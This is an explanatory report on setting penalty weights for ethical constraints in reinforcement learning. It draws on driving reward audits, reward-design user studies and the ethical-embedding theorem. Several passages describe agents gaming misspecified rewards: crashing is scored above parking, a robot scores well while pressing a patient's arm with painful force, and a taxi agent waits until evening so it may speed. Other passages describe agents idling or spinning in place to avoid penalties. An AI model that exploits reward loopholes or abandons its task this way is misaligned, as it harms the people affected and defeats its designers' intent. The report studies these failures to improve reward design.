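# Choosing the Size of an Ethical Penalty in Reinforcement Learning

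## What a penalty weight does to an agent's choices

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a web browser, and receives numerical rewards that score what it did. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward over one episode.

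Most of that reward is usually task reward, the points the agent earns for doing its job. Task reward rarely covers anything else. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) describes a survival game in which an agent that earns points only for progress will cut down a whole forest, or kill a harmless creature, for a few more points. So designers mark certain events as violations and subtract a set number of points, called the penalty weight and written λ, each time one occurs. With λ = 10, one violation cancels ten points of task reward.

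### The penalised objective

For a policy π, write R(π) for the task reward it earns in an average episode, and C(π) for the number of violations it commits in an average episode, which papers call the cost. Training with a penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

R(π) − λ × C(π)

The penalised objective prohibits nothing. A policy with many violations still scores highest if it collects enough reward, and a policy that does no work scores highest if every other policy ends up below zero. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes both failures, with too low a weight favouring policies that break the safety constraint and too high a weight favouring over-cautious policies with poor returns.

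The objective also depends only on averages. A policy that commits one violation in every tenth episode has the same C(π) as a policy that commits ten violations in every hundredth episode, so both receive the same penalty whatever the value of λ. Singh and colleagues argue that the difference matters for ethical harms, because good conduct in one episode does nothing for a creature that the agent harmed in another.

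### Three policies and three regimes

Suppose there are only three policies. The idle policy does nothing, so it earns 0 points and commits 0 violations. The careful policy earns 6 points and commits 0.1 violations per episode, or one in ten episodes. The careless policy earns 10 points and commits 2 violations. Their penalised scores are:

- idle: 0 − 0 × λ = 0
- careful: 6 − 0.1λ
- careless: 10 − 2λ

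Without a penalty, the careless policy scores 10 and the careful policy scores 6. Each unit added to λ lowers the careless policy's score by 2 and the careful policy's by only 0.1, so the two are equal when 10 − 2λ = 6 − 0.1λ, or λ ≈ 2.1. Above that value, the careful policy scores highest until λ = 60, where 6 − 0.1λ = 0 and it ties with the idle policy, which scores highest for any larger λ.

| λ | Idle | Careful | Careless | Best policy |
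|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.9 | 8 | careless |
| 3 | 0 | 5.7 | 4 | careful |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | −10 | careful |
| 100 | 0 | −4 | −190 | idle |

Below about 2.1 violations are underpriced: the best policy pays for them and still comes out ahead. Between 2.1 and 60 lies the workable range, where the best policy does the task and keeps violations low. Above 60 lies paralysis, where the agent avoids the task because that is the surest way to avoid the penalty. ("Workable" assumes that the designer can live with 0.1 violations per episode. The largest average cost a designer will accept is the budget, written d. With d = 0.05, the idle policy would be the only one of the three to comply, and the example would have no workable range.)

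The range is wide here, a factor of about 28, because the careful policy commits so few violations. If it committed 1 violation per episode instead of 0.1, the lower limit would rise to 4 and the upper limit would drop to 6. At 1.2 violations, both limits would be 5, leaving no range. With no violations, the careful policy would keep its 6 points at every λ, so the agent would choose it at any weight above 2, with no upper limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that in tasks where reward has no ceiling, no penalty guarantees that a violation never yields a net gain.

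In practice, the range of workable penalty weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone smaller than that circle. With λ = 1, the robot maximised reward and incurred massive penalties. With λ = 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Any fixed weight that worked in that set-up would have to lie between those two values. *OptLayer* (2017) reports a similar pair of failures for a simulated robot that had to avoid collisions. With a penalty of 20 points per collision, the agent never learned to avoid them, and with 1,000 points it collided less but explored too little.

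Real agents also have far more than three policies available, so inside these limits behaviour tends to shift by degrees. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking robot many times with different weights on wasted power, a procedure known as a sweep. As the weight went from 0 to 10, power use fell from 17.7 to 7.7 watts, while the error in following the commanded speed grew from 7.9% to 19.8%. (Energy is hardly an ethical matter, but the arithmetic of the penalty is the same.)

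### Why rescaling the task reward changes the penalty

Multiplying the task reward and the penalty weight λ by the same positive number multiplies every policy's penalised score by that number, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. When they are rescaled, only their ratio affects the ranking, so rescaling the task reward without adjusting λ can change which policy ranks highest.

The same λ can fall in any of the three regimes, depending on the scale of the task reward. In the example, λ = 10 is comfortably inside the workable range. Multiplying the task reward by ten gives the careless policy a score of 100 − 20 = 80 and the careful one 60 − 1 = 59, so the agent goes back to violating. Dividing the original task reward by ten instead gives the careful policy a score of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which is worse than idling.

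In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that multiplying the rewards by a factor ρ leaves the best policy within the budget unchanged, but the weight that produces it must also be multiplied by ρ. They trained agents on a simulated navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, adjusting the weight during training, and learning differed greatly across the three cases. They also warn that the balance between reward and cost can shift substantially within a single training run, so a weight can become too large or too small even when the reward function never changes.

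They corrected this by rescaling the penalty's share of each policy update so that task reward and penalty influence the update equally at λ = 1. With that correction, the three runs became nearly identical. Spoor and colleagues used the same correction in all their experiments. A λ from such a study is therefore no longer a number of points per violation, and copying it into an ordinary reward function would be a mistake.

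Copying an ordinary λ from one task to another is risky for the same reason. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) compares fixed weights on five simulated movement tasks and finds none that suits them all. Agents with very small weights scored about 4,000 on one task and 7,500 on another, while an agent with λ = 0.1 scored 200 on a swimming task. Because the task rewards are on such different scales, one would expect the right weight to differ between tasks, though the tasks surely differ in other ways too.

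### The break-even rule for a single risky act

The same reasoning applies to one decision. Suppose an act gains G points of task reward and causes a violation with probability p, and suppose it affects nothing later in the episode. On average the act adds G points and costs pλ, so it changes the penalised score by G − pλ. It is worthwhile while

G > pλ

or, equivalently, while λ is below G/p. (The switch from careless to careful in the example is the same rule on a larger scale: 4 extra points against 1.9 extra violations gives 4/1.9 ≈ 2.1.)

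A shortcut that earns 2 points and causes a violation one time in four stops being worthwhile at λ = 8. If it causes a violation only one time in a hundred, it stays worthwhile until λ = 200. Deterring rare harms therefore takes a large λ, which can also deter useful acts. If the job requires a step that earns 6 points and has a 5% risk of violation, that step stops being worthwhile at λ = 120, before the shortcut with the 1% risk does. As λ rises, the agent gives up acts in order of G/p, the points they earn per violation they cause, starting with the lowest, regardless of whether the designer considers them shortcuts or essential to the job.

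Singh and colleagues used the rule deliberately in one of their training schemes, which gave the agent an allowance of violations per episode, deducted 1 point for each, and stopped crediting task reward once the agent exceeded the allowance. In one version of the game, the violation was killing a passive creature, which was worth about 2.5 points. They set the deduction below that figure so that the agent would use its allowance, and with an allowance of one kill, it killed in roughly half of its episodes. In another version, the violation was harvesting too much wood, which was worth only about 1.1 points, barely more than the deduction, and the agents made little use of the allowance.

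### Two kinds of paralysis

An agent may do nothing because idling maximizes its objective, a behavior this report calls optimal idling. In the example, it begins at λ = 60, and better training would only make the agent idle more reliably. The extreme case is a penalty with no task reward, where no amount of work can offset a violation. *RLVP* (2026) calls the result the inaction trap and tests it in a controlled sweep. Training on the penalty alone drove task success to zero on every seed (a seed is one repetition of a training run with different random numbers), while runs without a penalty continued to make progress. The way to fix optimal idling is to change the ratio of penalty to task reward, by lowering λ or raising the task reward.

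The other kind is stuck learning, where a better policy than idling exists but training never reaches it. This can happen well inside the workable range, because the range describes only which policy is best, not whether training will find it. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries, and an untrained agent does not try the careful policy because it takes skill.

With λ = 10, the careful policy scores 5 and the idle one scores 0. A beginner that earns 1 point and commits 2 violations scores 1 − 20 = −19. It can improve immediately by doing less. Halving its activity halves the loss, and stopping altogether raises its score to 0. If it then tries again, it is still clumsy and loses points. To reach the careful policy's 5 points, it has to pass through policies that score worse than doing nothing.

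Learning the task first and ethical behavior later doesn't avoid this problem. The careless policy is already competent, but it scores 10 − 2λ, which is worse than idling once λ exceeds 5. At λ = 10, for example, it scores −10. So for λ between 5 and 60, which is most of the workable range, an agent that moves from clumsy to careless to careful must pass through policies that score worse than doing nothing.

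A penalty can leave an agent stuck in behavior that avoids the penalty but doesn't complete the task. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) describes an agent that had to find a target and lost points for collisions. Without a bonus for exploring, it settled into spinning in place, which avoids collisions, and had difficulty getting out of that behavior.

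Aractingi and colleagues trained a walking robot with a reward that contained one positive term, for following a commanded speed, and many penalties for things like slipping feet and jerky joints. The agent could learn to ignore the positive term and stand still, since standing still avoids several of the penalties at once. They therefore multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from zero to one, following Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. The robot first learned to move in any manner, and the penalties then refined the movement.

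The penalties reach their full weight by the end of training with or without the ramp, so the ramp changes how training proceeds but not the final objective. Averaged over three seeds, runs with the ramp followed the commanded speed better and reached a higher final reward. Runs without it learned more slowly, varied more, and kept the penalties low by sacrificing performance on the task. This is good evidence that learning got stuck without the ramp, but those runs also seem to have dropped the gradual introduction of rough ground, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the penalties.

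*The RL Perceptron* (2023) finds the same pattern in a theoretical analysis of a much simpler setting, a very small learning system that receives a reward for success and a penalty for failure. For some penalty sizes, learning has a single end point, which it reaches from a random start. For others, it has two stable end points, one good and one bad, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. If episodes are short enough, no penalty size produces two end points.

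An agent that idles may have found the best policy under the penalty, or it may have failed to learn a better one, and its behavior looks the same in both cases. The published result doesn't settle which explains the robot of Achiam and colleagues that earned nothing at λ = 5. A practical test is to train an agent with a penalty that rises gradually to the full weight. If the agent does the task at that weight and scores above zero, idling was not the best policy, and lowering λ would have been the wrong fix.

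The two main ways to set the weight λ are a fixed penalty and a Lagrange multiplier. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses λ before training and never changes it. With a Lagrange multiplier, the designer chooses a budget d for the average cost, and training raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it while the cost is under.

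## What audits and surveys show about penalties chosen by hand

Designers usually arrive at a fixed penalty by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train again. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021) asked researchers how they had designed their published reward functions, and all eight teams that described their process reported some version of this loop. Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

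A penalty chosen by hand still determines how much task reward offsets a given amount of harm, even if no one has calculated that amount of reward. Knox and colleagues calculated it for self-driving cars.

### Nine driving reward functions

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and picked 10 (arbitrarily, by their own account) for close study. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function, discounting, time step and the conditions that end an episode, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. One of the 10 tasks made collisions impossible, which left nine reward functions to compare.

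For each one, they estimated the return when the car reaches its destination, when it drives well until it crashes halfway, and when it stays parked. Presumably everyone with a stake would rank reaching the destination first, staying parked second and crashing last.

| Driving task | Collision penalty | Crash | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
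| Driving through a crowd | about 2,300 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, original CARLA simulator paper | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, learner first trained by imitation | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City driving from camera images | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
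| Racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crowd task, the paper's appendix prints a different crash return, apparently a slip. The penalty formula gives −2,342, which matches the probability published there.)

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher score than parking. The penalties are tiny next to what the car earns by moving. In the imitation-trained case, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so the 100 points it loses for hitting a pedestrian equal less than a fifth of a second of driving. In the CARLA case, the car earns one point per metre, and a collision that destroys it costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress. What mostly counts against crashing in these functions is that a crash ends the trip and forfeits the reward for the second half. (One of the seven is the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should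 not be held to real-world safety standards.)

All nine reward functions give success the highest score, so none of them makes parking the best choice for a car that can finish the trip safely. The audit found many violations that were penalized too lightly and no sign of penalties that kept cars from moving. Trial and error may partly explain this. A designer notices at once when a car won't move and lowers the penalty, but can easily attribute an occasional crash to unfinished training. Knox and colleagues also think that low collision penalties served partly to encourage exploration.

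### The crash rate at which parking becomes better

Two functions passed the ranking test, but that test compares parking with a certain crash, and a real trip carries only some risk of one. So the audit also computed an indifference point, the crash probability at which driving and parking have the same expected return. Below it, driving scores higher; above it, parking does. (Knox and colleagues state the point as a probability of success, which is one minus the crash probability used here.)

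Write S for the return of a successful trip, I for the return of staying idle, H for the return of a trip that ends in harm, and q for the crash probability. The two options tie when

(1 − q) × S + q × H = I

which gives

q = (S − I) / (S − H)

This is the break-even rule, solved for the risk instead of the penalty.

The intersection task makes a good worked example because its reward function is so short. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 points for a collision and gains 1 point for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so S = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps, so H = −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves runs out the 20-second limit, which is 100 steps, so I = −1. Then

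q = (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 1.8 / 10.9 ≈ 0.165

Driving therefore scores higher than parking for any car that crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the crash probability at the indifference point into distance per collision. At a probability of 16.5%, the car makes 0.835 / 0.165 ≈ 5.06 successful crossings for each crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car covers 5.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision. The same calculation for the crowd task gives a crash probability of 3.8% and a distance of 1.02 km. The other seven functions have no indifference point, because even a certain crash scores higher than parking.

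The human benchmarks were rough estimates of the distance US drivers cover per police-reported collision. They included drivers aged 50 to 60, who crash least, drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash most, and a hypothetical drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose risk Knox and colleagues set at 37 times the sober rate. None of the nine functions requires a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager. Under the most cautious function, which has a threshold of 1.02 km per collision, driving scores higher than parking even for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. That ratio implies about 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and about 75,000 km for the sober one.

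To match the drunk teenager, the intersection penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 points instead of 10, because 2,000 km is about 100,000 crossings and driving earns 1.8 points more than parking at each one.

The human figures cover every kind of road and leave out unreported collisions, while the simulated trip takes place entirely at an intersection, where there are probably more crashes per kilometre. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000, let alone the factor of about 18,000 for the intersection task.

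Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty as strict as their test requires could leave an agent that has just started learning stuck in the habit of not moving. They suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty's weight gradually during training, as the walking-robot researchers did.

### What the audit leaves open about trained agents

Even with an indifference point of one crash in six, the trained car should cross without crashing if it can, because success still scores highest. The comparison with parking can also make the penalty look more lenient than it is in other decisions, because parking means giving up the trip. Suppose the car at the intersection can instead wait one more second for a safer gap. Waiting loses 0.05 points and a crash loses about 10.9, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the crash risk by more than 0.05 / 10.9, or about one in 220.

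Training adds its own errors, which are hard to predict from the reward function alone. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a study of simulated driving, reports that replacing a simpler version of its reward function with a fuller one cut the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5% in lighter traffic but left it at about 62% in denser traffic. Only the complete version lowered the rate in denser traffic, to 38.8%. According to Knox and colleagues, most of the shaped-reward papers in the audit measured behaviour such as collisions but not return, so a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because of its reward function or because it had learned badly.

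The audit's returns also depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and they weight all rewards equally, however late they arrive. In nearly all the papers, training used discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. At a typical discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and in many of these simulators 100 steps is only 10 seconds. The car therefore learned from a somewhat different objective than the one in the table. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would leave the qualitative results unchanged, which seems right because the reward functions miss the human benchmark by so much.

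### How practitioners get the numbers wrong

To study how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. All 30 had studied or used reinforcement learning; most were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. The agent's real score was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at every step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. None of the four values was an ethical penalty, because nothing in the task was forbidden, but it is just as difficult to get their relative sizes right.

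Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards under which the best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Because the agent collects the reward at every step, it does best by standing at the water and drinking for the whole episode, hungry but earning 0.3 a step, even though the values look like a sensible ranking of the states. Here a small reward for a safe state makes idling optimal without any large penalty.

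Most participants (83%) reasoned by asking how good or bad each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Someone who sets a penalty by asking how bad a violation feels compared with finishing the job can also overlook how rewards add up, even though the agent may collect task reward hundreds of times in an episode.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether good reward values stay good when the learning algorithm or its settings change. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the grid world with one algorithm, varying either its learning rate or its discount factor, and ranked the functions by the agents' real scores. The rankings barely agreed, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. They then took 107 functions that participants had written, all of them valid in the easier layouts, and trained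 agents on each with four different algorithms. The correlations between algorithms ran from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these functions, agents earned a cumulative score of about 232,000 under one algorithm and 107 under another.

Participants' choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and dropped a function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The 68% warrants some caution because a win with one algorithm was enough, and the required margin was only 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, equivalent to four extra time steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The ranking experiments are stronger evidence, although they come from a single toy task and some of the disagreement is probably noise from averaging only 10 runs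 per function.

If the finding carries over to larger tasks, a penalty weight tuned by trial and error depends partly on the training algorithm. A team that switches algorithms can't assume that the old weight still works, even if the task and its rewards are unchanged.

### What has changed since

Both studies describe practice before 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the indifference-point audit on newer driving papers. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the simplest safety term is still a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise, and cites a dozen papers that use it. Other papers scale the penalty by the damage or by the car's speed at impact.

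Two small experiments suggest that practitioners still find reward numbers hard to read. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for the same food-and-water task. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the numbers alone, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 93% of the time when given a score for how well each function agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 sample episodes.

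A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners tune eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, without training any agents along the way. The five without the agreement score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained with their final weights landed on target in 20% of attempts. The six with the score made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on target in 63% of attempts. The groups are tiny, and the 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect set of weights and four useless ones would give.

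Language models now do much of the trial and error in designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and revise. Later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, with diminishing returns. In one case, an assistive robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation speeds up the search, but the score that guides it can still penalize harm too little.

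### Converting a penalty into a harm rate

A designer can run the indifference-point calculation before training anything. It takes three estimated returns: S for doing the job cleanly, I for doing nothing and H for doing the job with one violation. The ratio (S − I) / (S − H) is the harm rate at which working and idling have the same expected return. A result of 1 or more means that even a certain violation scores at least as well as idling, as in seven of the nine driving functions. If a violation doesn't end the episode, S − H equals the penalty λ. If it does, S − H equals λ plus the task reward the agent loses.

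A designer should also apply the break-even rule to the most tempting shortcut, since an agent can behave acceptably compared with idling and still take that shortcut.

A designer can calculate the penalty from an acceptable harm rate, but that rate has to come from outside the reward function. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, using figures such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life.

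In the earlier example, the careful policy earns 6 points before penalties and idling earns 0. A weight of 10 implies a tolerance of 6/10, or 0.6 violations per episode. A designer who will accept only one violation in a hundred episodes needs a weight of 600. At that weight, the careful policy, which commits a violation in one episode out of ten, scores 6 − 60 = −54. This is below the 0 for idling, so the designer has also decided that an agent no better than that should not do the job.

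## When a sufficient fixed weight exists and how to compute it

Comparing a few estimated returns shows which of those outcomes a penalty favours, but a trained agent has a vast number of policies open to it, and any of them might gain more reward from a violation than it loses to the penalty. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) prove that in any finite environment where an ethical policy exists, some fixed weight is large enough to make the best policy ethical. They also give an algorithm, which they call ethical embedding, for computing such a weight.

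### Ethical and ethical-optimal policies

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use three separate rewards: a task reward, a normative reward that is negative when the agent breaks a rule and zero otherwise, and an evaluative reward that is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and zero otherwise. They define ethical conduct on the normative and evaluative rewards separately, so an agent can't qualify as ethical by doing many praiseworthy things while ignoring the rules.

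A policy is ethical if no other policy earns more normative reward or more evaluative reward. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward of any ethical policy, so task reward matters only when choosing among ethical policies.

For a policy π, write V(π) for its expected task reward and E(π) for its expected ethical reward, the normative and evaluative parts added together. The agent trains on a single combined reward, and so looks for the policy with the highest value of

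V(π) + w × E(π)

If each violation has a normative reward of −1 and nothing counts as praiseworthy, this is the ordinary penalised objective, with w in place of λ. A weight is sufficient if every policy that maximises the sum is ethical-optimal.

The proof that a sufficient weight exists is short. Every unethical policy has a lower E than an ethical one, so it scores worse once w is large enough. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same situation), so a single finite weight is large enough for all the unethical ones. Above that weight, none of them is best. At least one deterministic policy is always best for a given reward, so that policy must be ethical. Ethical policies all have the same E, so the best one is the one with the highest task reward.

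### Computing the weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the algorithm's three steps with the Public Civility Game. Two agents walk to their goals, and garbage blocks one agent's way. That agent can throw the garbage at the other agent, push it to a bin, or get past it without doing either. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for reaching its goal. Throwing garbage at the other agent has a normative reward of −10, and putting it in the bin has an evaluative reward of 10.

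The first step computes the convex hull, the set of policies that score highest for at least one weight. An existing method, Convex Hull Value Iteration, does this by storing a set of reward combinations for each state of the environment instead of a single number, and dropping the combinations that no weight would favour. Three policies remain in the game:

| Policy | Task | Normative | Evaluative | Best when w is |
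|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: only obeys the rule | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The next step is to select the hull policies with the highest total ethical reward. The totals are −10, 0 and 2.4, so only the policy that uses the bin qualifies.

The last step finds a weight at which this policy, π*, beats every other policy ρ on the hull. Rearranging the inequality between their scores gives

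w > (V(ρ) − V(π*)) / (E(π*) − E(ρ))

The right-hand side is the task reward gained by being less ethical, divided by the ethical reward given up. It is the break-even rule again, applied to whole policies. For the unethical policy it is 4.08 / 12.4 ≈ 0.33, and for the regimented policy it is 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. The weight has to exceed the larger of the two, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest 0.71. They report that an agent trained in the resulting environment learned to take the garbage to the bin on the way to its goal. (The general algorithm imposes the inequality from every state, whereas the published calculation covers the starting state.)

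With w = 0.71, the penalty for throwing garbage is 7.1 points of task reward. About 2.4 points would have been enough to stop the throwing. The penalty is three times as large because the same weight also has to make the detour to the bin worthwhile.

At w = 0.71, the ethical policy scores only slightly higher than the regimented one, 2.29 to 2.27. A designer who expects imperfect training would presumably choose a higher weight, and can do so because every weight above 0.7 is sufficient. At w = 2, the ethical policy scores 5.39 and the regimented one still scores 2.27.

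The threshold depends on the discount factor as well as the listed rewards. The published values are consistent with a discount factor of 0.7 per step and with the three policies reaching the goal after three, four and five steps. If the same three policies were still the candidates at a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. A designer who changes the discount factor should therefore recompute the weight.

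The method has had little testing on anything harder. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed the field and found the Public Civility Game in four papers, all by the same team. Few test settings appeared in more than one team's work. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extended the method to several agents that learn together.

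### What the guarantee assumes

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) restates the result for the simpler case of one ethical reward, which is a fixed negative number for each violation and zero otherwise. If at least one ethical policy exists, some positive weight w makes every policy with the highest weighted score ethical-optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare the condition that an ethical policy exists to the principle that "ought implies can". With a single ethical reward, the condition rules out very little, because an ethical policy is one that no other policy outscores on that reward, and a finite environment with discounting always contains one. An ethical policy may still involve violations. If every policy harms someone, the least harmful policies count as ethical.

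A sufficient weight can cause paralysis. In the original example with three policies, idling has the fewest violations, so it is the only ethical policy and therefore the ethical-optimal one. The formula gives 6/0.1 = 60 for the careful policy (6 points, 0.1 violations) and 10/2 = 5 for the careless one (10 points, 2 violations), so any weight above 60 is sufficient. Paralysis also begins at 60, so the workable range, from 2.1 to 60, lies entirely below the weights that the theorem guarantees.

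A weight can be both sufficient and workable only when the agent can complete its task with as few violations as it would commit by doing nothing. This is true of the Public Civility Game but probably not of crossing a busy road.

The condition can fail when there are two ethical rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot on a narrow bridge that may have to push one person into the water to reach another who is drowning. If a designer codes the push as a violation and the rescue as praiseworthy, the policy with the best normative reward never pushes anyone, while the policy with the best evaluative reward always performs the rescue. No policy does both, so none is ethical in the required sense, and the theorem does not guarantee that a sufficient fixed weight exists.

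The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome of every action. Designers often use reinforcement learning because they lack such a model. Even with one, computing the hull takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving the environment for a single reward, where n is the number of policies on the hull. Without a model, a designer can train agents at several weights and apply the formula to the agents' measured rewards and violations, but the result covers only the policies that training found.

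Both the proof and the computation require a finite environment. Suppose a car can exceed a safe speed by any amount e, which gains it e points and causes a violation with probability e². If each violation carries a penalty of λ points, the gain exceeds the expected penalty whenever e > λe², or e < 1/λ. A penalty of 100 points still leaves it worthwhile to speed by less than 0.01, and a penalty of 10,000 by less than 0.0001. No fixed weight eliminates speeding entirely, although a large one makes the harm negligible. A finite environment avoids the problem because it has a smallest possible departure from ethical conduct.

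Neufeld also proves that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, because multiplying every punishment by the same positive number leaves them unchanged, and so sets it to −1. The size does matter in the weighted score, where the effective penalty is w times the size of the punishment. The designer still has to choose w so that this product is appropriate, and a punishment of −10 needs a tenth of the weight that a punishment of −1 does.

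### Task reward without a ceiling

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, advises against treating violations as a penalty because no penalty is safe when task reward has no upper limit. The thesis compares the problem to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite gain outweighs any finite loss. If a violation can lead to an arbitrarily large reward, every λ is too small to deter some violations. The existence proof then fails because it picks the unethical policy that needs the largest weight, and no such policy exists.

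The objection doesn't contradict the theorem, since a finite environment with discounting always has a ceiling on the agent's return. If the agent can earn at most 10 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its return can't exceed 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points. The objection applies to endless tasks without discounting and to environments where rewards can grow without limit. It also matters in practice when designers don't know the ceiling and would have to guess it.

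The thesis proposes ranking violations strictly before reward. The agent learns to estimate the task reward and the number of violations that will follow each action. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it takes the one with the highest expected reward. In the thesis's example, a taxi near a waiting customer can stop on the road for an expected 100 points and one violation, or drive at 70 km/h for 80 points and one violation. It can also drive on to a parking spot without a violation, for 60 points at 50 km/h or 40 points at 30 km/h. The agent chooses 50 km/h because it has the higher reward of the two options without a violation.

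An agent with a fixed penalty λ chooses the same action if λ exceeds 40, the difference between 100 and 60. Multiplying the task rewards by ten raises that threshold to 400 but doesn't change the ranked agent's choice. Strict ranking therefore removes the problems of unbounded reward and rescaling.

When reward is bounded, the weighted and ranked approaches can lead to the same behaviour. Neufeld compared them on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, where eating the ghost earned 200 points but counted as a violation. An agent trained only on game score ate 0.851 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of games. The weighted and ranked agents learned the same policy, which ate 0.142 ghosts per game and won 82% of games.

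In theory, both agents should have committed fewer violations than they did. When Neufeld added a program that blocked forbidden moves during play, both agents ate only 0.001 ghosts per game and won slightly more often. Nearly all the remaining violations were therefore avoidable, and neither agent had reached the ethical-optimal policy. The weight probably wasn't the cause, since the ranked agent has no weight and did no better.

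### Whether strict ranking causes paralysis

A ranked agent behaves as if λ were infinite. If a safer action is available, it will not accept even a one-in-a-million risk of violation for any amount of reward, and doing nothing is often the safest action. In the original example the agent would idle, because idling leads to 0 violations and the careful policy leads to 0.1. Strict ranking therefore leads to paralysis unless the agent can do the job without adding any risk.

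In the thesis's simulated taxi tasks, the strictly ranked agent learned to pick up and deliver passengers without violations. In one version it earned 77 points, when the maximum without violations was 79. In another version, the agent lost no points by waiting for a passenger, and speeding was permissible in the evening with a passenger on board. The agent waited until evening so that it could speed. It completed the task without breaking any rules, though a passenger might have disliked how it did so.

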